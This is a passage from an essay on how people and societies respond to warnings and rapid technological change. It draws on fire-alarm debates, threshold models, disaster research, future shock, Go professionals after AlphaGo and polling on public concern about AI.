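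This evidence is thin, because the psychologist who ran the televised experiment never published it and the stories from Woolworths are hard to check. But even a few failures cast doubt on the idea that alarms work through common knowledge. If people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be sure that the others regard leaving as normal. The others can't be sure either, so they can't all know that everyone knows leaving is normal.

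Grace thought that alarms work in several more ordinary ways. They wake people up, make a noise that is unpleasant to stay near, and give cautious people a reason to cite other than their own fear.

Most importantly, fire alarms often have an authority behind them. Students leave a dormitory when the alarm rings because the university requires it and staying would mean an argument with the staff. Whoever wrote that rule did so calmly, long before any fire, and didn't risk looking frightened. By this account, people don't need to agree that there is a danger if someone with authority has already decided what they must do when the alarm rings. Agreeing on similar triggers in advance is one option for AI.

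Grace also described a different way that groups usually come to take a danger seriously. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and says maybe they can, and a third gets up to look. The worry grows or fades as people compare impressions. She thought society came to worry about climate change, the ozone layer, genetic engineering and nuclear weapons in much this way, without a single moment that made concern respectable.

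The lone student in the smoke experiment is a poor model for a debate in which a few people have already committed themselves to expressing concern. Those people can support one another, and newcomers can conform to either the concerned group or the unconcerned one. Expressing concern may even become a sign of belonging to one political side, so that its members feel embarrassed if they *don't* do it.

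Yudkowsky and Grace are partly arguing about different things. The smoke experiment supports his claim that people hold back when the evidence is ambiguous and others are watching. It doesn't support his account of how alarms free people to act, because Latané and Darley never used an alarm, and Grace's argument is stronger here. His prediction that no sign short of AGI will settle the matter doesn't depend on how alarms work, and Grace said she was agnostic about that prediction.

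So far that prediction has done fairly well. In 2017 he imagined future sceptics pointing out that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. Chatbots have since made that objection hard to sustain, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is. On the other hand, he expected that people would feel foolish talking about imminent AGI until very near the end. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. It is now quite respectable to worry about AGI, and it became so by degrees, roughly as Grace described. (Yudkowsky could answer that this *is* very near the end.)

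The examples in Grace's reply show that people became concerned, but not that they did so in time. One reader objected that if gradual discussion worked well, COVID-19 would not have gone as badly as it did. The response to ozone depletion is usually considered a success, but chemists published their warning in 1974 and governments did not sign the treaty limiting the responsible chemicals until 1987. A process that takes thirteen years even when it goes well offers little reassurance about a danger that might develop in months, unless most of the discussion has happened beforehand.

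### How a quiet group can suddenly act

Grace's picture of growing concern doesn't explain why concern sometimes spreads to everyone and sometimes stops with a few people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter offered a simple explanation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He assumed that each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else has. Granovetter called such people instigators because his main example was a riot.

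In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts first. The person with threshold 1 then joins. Now two people are acting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 have acted.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the instigator still acts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of people who act falls from 100 to 1. An observer comparing the two crowds would probably conclude that the first was angry and the second was content.

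*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for everyone to act. For every L from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. In the second crowd this fails at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. If the gap were instead at 60, sixty people would act before the spread stopped. The people who are nearly willing to go first therefore have an effect far out of proportion to their number.

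A group can fail to act even when every member is willing to join in. If all 100 people had a threshold of 1, each would act once one other person had, but nobody would go first.

Real people are less mechanical than this. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the strict threshold with a probability of acting:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the group acting, both as percentages, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of joining when only 1% of the group is acting. People who join early in this way can keep a movement going across a small gap in thresholds. In the simulations, a little of this randomness made outcomes more predictable, because they no longer depended on one person. The randomness could also start a movement in a group with too few instigators, and both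 effects were stronger in larger groups.

If real crowds behave like these simulated ones, a whole society's reaction is unlikely to depend on one missing individual. But the society can still stay quiet for a long time and then change abruptly. Suppose the instigator in a crowd of 100 has a threshold of 0 and everyone else's is four higher than in Granovetter's first example, so the next person acts only once five others have. Suppose also that each of these higher thresholds falls by one every year as people become more worried. An observer would see only one person acting for the first three years, and all 100 acting in the fourth.

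The economist Timur Kuran added a reason why such changes come as a surprise. People often say what is safe in public and keep their real opinions to themselves. He called this preference falsification, and used it to explain the fall of the communist governments of eastern Europe in 1989. Many citizens disliked their government but assumed that most others supported it, or at least would not join a protest. As protests grew, each person who joined made joining less dangerous for the next. Four months after the Berlin Wall fell, a polling institute asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected such a revolution. Only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

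Those East Germans had known their own opinions all along but not other people's, and the same ignorance can arise without a secret police. In 2022 Gregg Sparkman and colleagues reported a survey of more than 6,000 Americans about climate policy. Between 66% and 80% supported the major policies in the survey, but people guessed on average that only 37–43% of the country did. Someone who underestimates support by that much will think a movement has far fewer potential members than it does.

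A public statement can correct the mistake. When many people sign the same letter, as AI company employees did in July 2026, each learns who else is willing to express the view publicly. A private poll of the same people might find as much agreement, but it would not show any of them that it was safe to speak.

These models explain sudden changes better than they forecast them. Nobody can observe a person's threshold directly, and people may not know their own. After a revolution, one can always say that discontent had been hidden, and if no revolution comes, one can say that a gap in people's thresholds stopped it. Granovetter warned against inferring what people want from what the group does. The public could therefore appear calm about AI whether people are very worried or hardly worried at all.

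### What people do in real disasters

Sociologists have studied how people behave in floods, fires and explosions since shortly after the Second World War. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, spent much of his career arguing against the popular belief that crowds in danger panic. Survivors more often describe people being slow to react.

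People tend to explain away a warning at first. When Thomas Drabek interviewed families who had evacuated before a 1965 flood in Denver, he found that many had not believed the first warning, whoever it came from. They then tried to confirm it by ringing relatives, asking neighbours, turning on the radio or going to look at the river. Disaster researchers call this stage milling, and it is much like the exchange of impressions that Grace described.

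Milling happens even when the danger is enormous. Federal investigators found that around 70% of survivors of the 2001 World Trade Center attacks had talked with other people before trying to leave. Many also collected belongings, made phone calls or shut down their computers. Some of this was reasonable, since people in the undamaged tower did not know a second aircraft was coming and for a time heard announcements that their building was safe.

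One person with a clear message can shorten the delay. In 1977 a fire broke out at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, a large Kentucky nightclub. Walter Bailey, an 18-year-old busboy, walked onto the stage during a comedy act, took the microphone, pointed out the exits and told the audience to leave. Some people thought he was part of the show. Many others left, and survivors credited him with saving hundreds of lives, although 165 people died. He had no formal authority, but he ended the uncertainty about what to do.

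Quarantelli thought that panic does happen, but only under rather special conditions, chiefly when people believe that the way out is closing and that nobody will help. Outside those conditions, people usually stay with their families and friends and help strangers. John Drury and colleagues studied survivors of the 2005 London bombings and found many accounts of cooperation among passengers who had never met, and few of selfish behaviour.

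A bank run comes closer to Quarantelli's special conditions. When Silicon Valley Bank got into difficulty in March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. They had good reason to hurry, because the last to ask might not have got their money, and each withdrawal made waiting riskier for the rest. So the public can react within hours if people know exactly what to do and stand to lose by being late. It is less clear what an ordinary person would rush to do on hearing that an AI system had become dangerously capable.

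Officials still often expect panic, and may withhold or soften a warning to prevent it. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess have called officials' own fear in such situations "elite panic". If people's first reaction is to doubt and check, withholding information is usually a mistake because it delays them in confirming that the danger is real. A family in Denver could walk to the river and look at the water, but people outside an AI company generally can't inspect its newest system, so they would depend on what its staff, its rivals and the government chose to tell them.

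## How individuals react to rapid change and to being surpassed

Fires and floods are usually over within days. When a technology keeps changing for years, people have to keep adjusting, and some writers have worried that the adjusting itself could make them ill.

In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler argued that people were already suffering stress and disorientation because too much was changing in too short a time. He named this condition "future shock" and called it a real sickness. He compared it to the culture shock of a traveller who finds that familiar signs no longer mean what they did at home. Unlike the traveller, someone whose own society has changed cannot return to the one they knew.

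Toffler thought that the speed of change was harmful in itself, whatever the direction. He proposed that each person has an "adaptive range" of novelty and copes badly with too little or too much. He admitted that there was less direct evidence about too much novelty, though his book depended on that part of the claim.

### Toffler's evidence

Toffler drew some of his evidence from physiology. When something unexpected happens, a person's pupils widen, their muscles tense and their heart rate changes. He argued that each reaction wears the body down a little, so a society with more novelty would have sicker people. But he relied on a theory by the Soviet scientist E. N. Sokolov, in which the brain compares each new signal with what it has stored and holds back the reaction if it finds a match. On that theory, people should stop reacting to novelties that resemble earlier ones, which is called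 habituation. A person's twentieth new phone may therefore strain them much less than the first.

Toffler also described people in extreme situations. A British soldier in Burma fell asleep under machine-gun fire. After a tornado hit Waco, Texas, in 1953, a girl climbed through a music shop's broken window, calmly bought a record and left while objects were still flying around inside. Toffler saw the same confusion, irritability and apathy in soldiers, disaster victims and bewildered travellers, and concluded that overstimulation was the common cause. However, the soldiers were also exhausted and in danger of death, and the disaster victims had often lost homes or relatives, which may explain their reactions better than novelty does.

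Toffler's best evidence came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who published a scale of 43 common life events in 1967. They asked 394 people to rate how much readjustment each event required compared with marriage, which they set at 500, and then divided the average ratings by ten. The death of a spouse scored 100, moving house 20 and a holiday 13. A person's score was the total for all the events they went through in a year. The scale counted pleasant events as well as unpleasant ones, which suited Toffler's view that change itself was the problem.

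Rahe and his colleague Ransom Arthur tested the scale on about 3,000 men aboard three American cruisers. Before a voyage of about six months, the men reported the changes in their lives over the past year, and the researchers later checked the ships' medical records. The 10% of men who reported the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% who reported the least. The design was fairly good because the men described their lives before they fell ill, and the researchers did not have to rely on anyone's memory of being ill.

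### How well the scale predicts illness

*How Stress Is Related to Age, Education, Physical Activity, Body Mass Index*, a study of Polish men, gives the usual interpretation of the scores, in which someone who scores 150–199 has a 37% chance of a serious illness within two years. The chance is 51% for scores of 200–299 and 79% for scores above 300. On these figures, the scale appears to be a strong predictor of illness.

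Other researchers have found it much weaker. *The social readjustment rating scale* (Wallace, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) cites a review which concluded that life events probably explained no more than 9% of the variation in illness, which corresponds to a correlation of at most 0.3 (0.3 squared is 0.09).

The two pictures are compatible. If life change and illness both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 70% of the tenth of people with the most change will be sicker than the median person, compared with about 30% of the tenth with the least. That gap between the extreme groups is large, much like the one on the cruisers, but knowing one person's score would reduce the typical error in predicting their health by only about 5%.

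Rahe later took a more cautious view. In *Life Change and Illness Studies* (1976), Rahe and Arthur reported that about 30% of people with very high scores in the early research did not fall ill in the following year. They thought the outcome depended on how people saw the events, what they had been through before, whom they could turn to and how they coped.

Some items on the scale may also be results of illness. A change in sleeping habits, for example, could come from a new job or from depression. A newer questionnaire counts stressful events over a lifetime, and *The Stress and Adversity Inventory for Adults (Adult STRAIN) in Brazilian Portuguese* reports that this count correlates at 0.44 with mental health complaints and 0.37 with physical ones. These correlations are respectable, but people who feel bad may remember more bad events. Each extra stressor was associated with only about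 3% more doctor-diagnosed health problems.

In 2021, Wallace and colleagues asked 540 mostly British adults to rate the same events. The ratings were higher than in 1967, though in broadly the same order. Participants still rated everything against marriage, so the increase could equally mean that people now find change harder or that marriage now changes their lives less.

A larger problem for Toffler is that none of the 43 events is directly about technology. The scale would support his argument only if faster technological progress brought more bereavements, divorces, moves and job changes. Toffler did predict that people would become more nomadic, but Americans became less so. About one in five moved house each year in the 1960s, compared with fewer than one in ten by the early 2020s. Technology can evidently change a great deal while people's lives, as Holmes and Rahe measured them,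 become more settled.

### Whether people adapted

*Future Shock Revisited* (APF Compass, 2015), by a professional futurist, argues that people proved more adaptable and resilient than Toffler forecast. Research on much worse experiences than new technology suggests similar resilience. In 2018, Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues combined 54 studies that followed people after events such as bereavement, serious injury and military deployment. About two-thirds of people had little distress throughout, and roughly one in ten had lasting distress. But most of those events had an end, after which people could start to recover.

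The music historian Ted Gioia's gloomier objection, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, is that technology has numbed people instead of shocking them. He points to subway passengers staring at their phones. One of his readers replied that numbness is what happens to someone in shock after a car accident.

Toffler listed apathy and withdrawal among the symptoms of future shock, so a public that seems calm could still be suffering from it. But if both agitation and calm count as future shock, the theory can explain almost any public mood after the fact, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

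Toffler's description of the "specialist" may be more useful than his diagnosis. As retold in a blog post also called *Future Shock*, the specialist keeps up with every innovation in one narrow field but is closed to new ideas outside it. A doctor or banker, for example, might use the latest AI at work every day without ever asking what it means for schools or governments. Colleagues would consider such a specialist well adapted, but the specialist would be little help in recognising a larger change.

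### Social acceleration

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa agrees with Toffler that modern life has sped up, but locates the problem in society rather than in the nervous system. In *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005, he describes how technology, social change and the pace of everyday life speed up together.

Faster technology often fails to give people more free time. Rosa's explanation is that they use it to do more. Suppose someone used to write ten letters a day at ten minutes each, which took 100 minutes. Email cuts the time to five minutes a message, but if everyone now expects forty messages a day, writing them takes 200 minutes. Nobody can simply go back to ten, because colleagues and competitors now write forty. Rosa thinks whole economies work like this and have to keep growing just to remain stable.

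He also argues that the present is "contracting", meaning that the period over which people can rely on past experience to know what to expect is getting shorter. An apprentice could once expect to use the same skills for a lifetime, but may now have to replace them several times. People can be extremely busy and still feel that nothing really changes, which Rosa calls a frenetic standstill.

A theory this broad is difficult to test. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found from time diaries that Americans had several more hours of leisure a week in 2003 than in 1965, which doesn't fit well with the idea that everyone is running out of time. Rosa could reply that people now try to fit more into each free hour. Still, his account, unlike Toffler's, explains why people may be unable to slow down even when they know they would be happier if they did. If he is right, advising individuals to manage their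 stress will do little while everyone around them keeps speeding up.

### Future shock levels

Some ideas for future technologies are so strange that people refuse to discuss them. In 1999 Yudkowsky proposed a scale of "future shock levels" for how much technological change a person can consider calmly.

| Level | What the person can discuss calmly |
|---|---|
| 0 | Technology already in everyday use |
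| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred |
| 2 | An end to ageing, travel between planets, major genetic engineering |
| 3 | Machines that build things atom by atom, human-level AI, copying a mind into a computer |
| 4 | Intelligence far beyond human level, and the end of life as people know it |

He advised introducing people to ideas about one level above their own, because anything further would sound frightening or absurd. *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, from the pro-nanotechnology Foresight Institute, adds a rough test. People have probably found their level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones seem flaky.

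In a mailing-list message of October 2000, Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone was using the scale for the technologies that fascinated them, when he had meant it for the ones that no longer shocked them.

*Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a post on LessWrong, raises a different objection. Suppose an ignorant futurist gives a 20% chance each to molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion, while a better-informed one gives them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%. Both expect 0.8 new technologies on average. But if each imagines only the most likely future, the first sees no new technology and the second sees molecular manufacturing. The second then seems to have a higher shock level, although the difference comes from ignoring everything below 50%.

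This is a good criticism of how people picture the future, but it treats the levels as beliefs. One commenter instead compared them to a fear of heights. A person who stands near a cliff every day for a month will become less afraid without changing their mind about how high it is.

The comparison also shows why calm is an ambiguous sign. Someone used to cliffs can think more clearly near them, but may also step closer to the edge. Nobody seems to have tested whether people higher on the scale make better judgements about technology, so it is best treated as describing a familiar social difficulty. Talking calmly about superhuman AI is also very different from meeting a machine that is better at one's life's work.

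### Go players after AlphaGo

Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players in history, lost to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo by four games to one in March 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) quotes an interview in which Lee said that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and wonder whether the moves he knew were right. At that point he concluded that he needed to study more.

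Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that he had become unable to enjoy the game. He had also had a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been the only cause. But by his own account, he lost his reason for playing, which was to be the best.

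Fan Hui, the European champion, reacted differently. He lost to AlphaGo by five games to nil in October 2015 and then worked with DeepMind as an adviser. He thought playing against the program had improved his own game.

Shin and colleagues studied what happened to the profession as a whole. They collected more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used KataGo, another superhuman Go program, to simulate 10,000 continuations, and compared the player's chance of winning after the move with the chance after the program's preferred move. A smaller gap gave the move a higher score on their Decision Quality Index.

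For 66 years the quality of play hardly rose. It improved sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

To measure originality, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their data. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50. Scores rose after 2016, even though they should drift downwards over time as each year's games add to the stock of known sequences.

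The quality of original moves changed even more than their timing:

| Type of move | Change in quality after superhuman AI |
|---|---|
| Familiar | +0.60 |
| Novel | +1.11 |

Before superhuman AI, professional players' novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points.

Shin and colleagues found several signs that players had done more than memorise the computer's moves. About 40% of human moves matched the program's choice, but the other 60% improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 still improved. Players also gave better replies when an opponent had just departed from the computer's line, where a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.

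These results make pure memorisation unlikely. Players may still have picked up general habits from the programs, but that is roughly what learning from a better player means. The study compares play before and after 2016 but has no comparison group of professionals who weren't exposed to the new programs, so other changes in training could have contributed. AI is still the most likely cause, because the shift was abrupt and followed decades of little change.

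Lee's retirement doesn't contradict the finding that professional players improved. Shin and colleagues measured how well people played, and a player can get better at the game while caring about it less.

### Anxiety and motivation at work

Few other occupations have records as good as those of professional Go, and much of the evidence on how workers feel about AI comes from one-off surveys or interviews. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews that its own AI model had conducted with 1,250 professionals. Of the 1,000 in the general workforce sample, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future and 65% were satisfied with its role in their work, so many evidently felt both. Anthropic sells the kind of product it was asking about, and a single round of interviews can't show whether the anxiety was growing or fading.

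Experiments can show causes, but they usually track effects only for minutes. In 2025 Suqing Wu and colleagues published four online experiments in which 3,562 participants did tasks such as writing a performance review, either alone or with a generative AI model. The AI improved their work. But when participants who had used it then did another task alone, their reported motivation fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%. This may be the ordinary letdown of losing a helpful tool. The effect would matter more if it lasted, but the experiments could not show whether it does.

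Being surpassed by a machine can hurt less than being surpassed by a person. Armin Granulo and colleagues reported in 2019 that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but would rather lose their own job to a robot. Losing to a robot felt less insulting, since few people compare their worth with a machine's, although participants worried more about their long-term prospects. These situations were mostly imagined. The comparison with a machine clearly mattered to Lee, whose rank was a large part of his identity.

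Studies that follow workers over time are less alarming. Osea Giuntella and colleagues (2025) used a German survey that followed the same people from 2000 to 2020. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI showed no significant decline in well-being or mental health compared with others, and their physical health may have improved slightly. When they instead measured exposure by workers' own reports of using AI, they found small falls in satisfaction with life and work. The data end two years before ChatGPT, so they mostly cover AI that few workers would have seen as a rival.

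For a 2025 study, Byung-Jik Kim and colleagues surveyed 381 South Korean employees at three points in time. Those whose firms had adopted more AI felt less safe about speaking up at work, and people who felt less safe were more depressed later. Ethical leadership weakened the link. The order of the questions makes it plausible that AI adoption contributed to depression by making employees feel less safe, but firms that adopt AI quickly may be stressful for other reasons.

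### Reactance

People also get angry about new technology when they feel that someone is forcing it on them. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm called this reactance, the urge to resist when a freedom seems to be under threat, or to win it back. The urge grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat.

In one experiment, Brehm and colleagues asked students to rate some records and promised them a free choice of one. When the students learned that a particular record would not be available, they liked it more than before. Similarly, an employee who was willing to try an AI assistant may become hostile to it once the company makes it compulsory.

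Reactance seems to depend on whether people think the matter is settled. In 2012 Kristin Laurin and colleagues told participants about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Relative to a comparison group, participants viewed the plan more favourably if they heard that it was certain to happen, and less favourably if they heard that there was still a small chance of stopping it. In later field studies, Laurin found, for example, that people became more accepting of a ban on plastic water bottles soon after it took effect, before they could have had much experience of it.

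Reactions to speed limits and water bottles are only a limited guide to how people will react to AI. But if people respond to AI in the same way, they may be angriest while its adoption still looks avoidable, and may accept it quickly once it seems inevitable. Their acceptance would be little evidence of whether the technology had turned out to be safe.

### Who copes well

A sense of control is one of the better-supported predictors of adjustment. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2016 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. Rahe and Arthur's emphasis on having people to turn to fits the Korean finding about leadership. Money matters too, since unemployment often leaves people less satisfied with life for years.

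People may adjust better when they value the work itself than when they value being the best at it, but this is more of a guess. The difference between Fan and Lee suggests it, but they are only two people, Fan was not the best in the world to begin with, and DeepMind had given him a part in the program's success.

None of the AI studies described here measured how the same people felt before and after a machine overtook them at what they did best. A study that did so would need to start while people were still ahead and follow them through several generations of AI. Without one, it is hard to know whether the anxiety found in surveys is an early sign of lasting distress or a reaction that fades with familiarity.

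Go players also had advantages that others may lack. The rules of their game stayed the same, the programs could do nothing to them except beat them at Go, and they had years to study how the programs played. In a hard takeoff, people might have only weeks to get used to one system before a far more capable one replaced it.

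## How public alarm rises and fades

Most people hear about a new technology from journalists, politicians and one another long before it changes their own lives. Public worry can therefore grow or shrink while the danger stays the same. Three proposed models of how this happens have different implications for how long people will stay worried about AI.

### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even when it is important and unsolved. At first only experts and campaigners care. Then something alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem. Once they realise what a solution would cost, their interest gradually declines. After that, the problem returns to the news only occasionally.

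Downs expected this cycle only for problems that caused most people little suffering, came from something that benefited many people, and had stopped making exciting news. He also thought that the agencies and laws created during the alarm usually outlasted it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of this on the American government and found that organisational activity peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. If that holds generally, reformers have a short time to create new agencies and laws.

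Downs's own example was pollution. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked about the country's biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment had lasted. So people can stop thinking about an issue without changing their minds about it. Pollsters who ask "Are you worried about pollution?" will miss this drop in attention, because the question reminds people of the issue.

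### The social amplification of risk

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to risks that experts consider minor. They argued that news of an accident passes through "stations" such as scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends. Each station leaves out some details, stresses others and adds its own conclusions. People then react to the version that reaches them, and their reactions can lead to lost sales, stricter rules or distrust of similar technologies.

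Kasperson and colleagues' main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. The stations can also weaken a signal. The public took relatively little interest in smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, although all three were serious, well-documented dangers.

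On this model, the number of people harmed is a poor guide to how the public will react to an AI accident. The reaction would also depend on who reported the accident, whom they blamed and what they said it meant for the future. *Social amplification of risk*, a study of 128 hazard events, found that social processes substantially shaped an event's impact, but that amplification was also systematically related to the characteristics of the risk, so reactions were not arbitrary. However, Kasperson and colleagues described their work as a "fledgling" framework and left open whether it could ever predict a particular reaction, which is much harder than recognising amplification afterwards.

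### Technology panics

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) defines a technology panic as a time when the general population worries intensely about a technology. In 1941, for example, the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. Similar worries followed about comic books, television, video games and social media.

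Orben, a psychologist, describes four stages. People become worried about a technology, often because they connect it with some other change, such as rising delinquency. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them look tough on companies and protective of children, and they ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start again with the questions earlier researchers asked about earlier technologies. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

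If AI follows this pattern, people will stop worrying about it when they find something else to worry about, whether or not anyone has shown that AI is safe. But Orben's cases are mostly about children's leisure, so it's doubtful how well the model fits a technology that adults expect to take their jobs.

Orben's definition of "panic" requires only intense worry, but in ordinary speech a panic is an overreaction, so calling something a panic assumes that the danger was small. The famous examples appear to support this assumption because people remember the fears that now seem silly. A fairer test would be to list everything people feared in, say, 1950 and count how many fears proved right.

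The alarm over leaded petrol was justified, but someone writing in 1930 could easily have described it as a technology panic. In 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery, and New York City banned the fuel. In 1926 a government committee found no good reason for a ban, sales resumed, and the alarm died down. The United States did not begin phasing lead out of petrol until the 1970s, by which time the fuel had exposed generations of children to lead, which damages the brain.

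Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk for the public to distort. But saying that people have amplified a risk requires a baseline, which in practice is usually the experts' estimate. There is no agreed estimate for the dangers of advanced AI.

### What Americans thought of Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. A year later, Donald Michael, a social psychologist and physicist who had gone through the polls and interviews, spoke about the American reaction at a seminar in Washington. His talk, published in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), gives a rather different account from popular histories, which often describe the United States as a country in shock.

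The *New York Times* gave Sputnik a three-row headline. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* ran a short article on page three, the same week the World Series came to Milwaukee. Michael thought most Americans' attitude was closer to the Milwaukee paper's.

The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13% of its sample thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind. Another 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. In a Gallup sample from Washington and Chicago, only half considered Sputnik a blow to American prestige, and 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance. In Minnesota, 65% believed the country could put up a satellite within thirty days, though it took almost four months.

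Some of this calm came from not knowing what a satellite was. Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of one. In a Baltimore survey, only about 17% had a realistic idea of what satellites were, and that figure hardly changed after the launch, even though the press published a great deal of popular science. People had little reason to be frightened if they didn't realise that a rocket able to launch a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean.

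The interviews mostly matched the polls. A reporter in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, found that people typically answered with a grin and a joke. But Samuel Lubell, who talked to people in New Jersey, thought some were hiding misgivings and wanted the country to do something.

Worry probably grew during the autumn. The Soviets launched a much heavier satellite, carrying the dog Laika, on 3 November, and the first American attempt failed on 6 December when the rocket exploded after rising a few feet. Gallup soon found that half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. American Heritage presents this result as evidence that the press had persuaded its readers. But 49% of the Opinion Research Corporation's sample had also said the United States was behind, dangerously or otherwise. The questions were different, so the two polls can't show how far opinion had moved.

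### How alarm in Washington produced new institutions

Even among journalists and politicians, the alarm took several days to build, according to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*. They first had to work out what the satellite meant for national security. President Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that it posed "no additional threat to the United States". *Life* magazine later published an article called "The Case for Being Panicky".

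Michael said that many people in Washington and the press used Sputnik to pursue their own grievances. George Reedy, an aide to the Democratic Senate leader Lyndon Johnson, told Johnson that the issue could wreck the Republicans and make him president, and Johnson opened hearings in November. The Army's rocket engineers, whom the government had passed over for the first satellite, got permission to launch one. People who had wanted federal money for schools could now argue that defence required it.

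According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, the outcry in the American press persuaded the Soviets to go ahead with the second Sputnik and forced Eisenhower to expand his own satellite plans. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, this would be a secondary impact, since the reaction to one launch helped to cause the next.

New institutions followed quickly. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to fund ambitious military research. On 2 September, Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about a billion dollars over four years for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and languages. The space agency NASA opened on 1 October, just under a year after the launch.

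Michael believed that politicians had mistaken newspaper coverage for public opinion and acted on an alarm that most people did not feel. They could also act quickly because much of the work had already been done. NASA grew out of an aeronautics agency that had existed since 1915, and members of Congress had been working on education bills before Sputnik. The alarm gave these people an opportunity, but it would have been much less useful to anyone starting from nothing.

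### American opinion on AI since ChatGPT

The longest comparable series on AI comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results so far:

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
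|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew ran its 2022 survey about two weeks later and its 2023 survey around the start of August, so the one large rise in concern happened in under eight months. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). At least a third of the country was therefore more concerned than excited about AI without having used ChatGPT, presumably because of what other people had said about AI.

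The total has hardly changed since then, although AI has improved greatly, but younger and older adults have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. The samples for single age groups are fairly small (the whole 2026 survey had 3,488 people), so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. Still, the older group's figure fell in every survey after 2023, which would be unusual if the decline were due to chance.

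Pollsters get very different numbers depending on how they ask. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly recruited people. He left out polls that anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample.

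All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI. The share of positive answers depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle option. Pew offered one, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 34% chose more good. Ipsos ran the newest survey for ABC News and the *Washington Post* from 9 to 13 October 2026. Of the 2,545 adults surveyed, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

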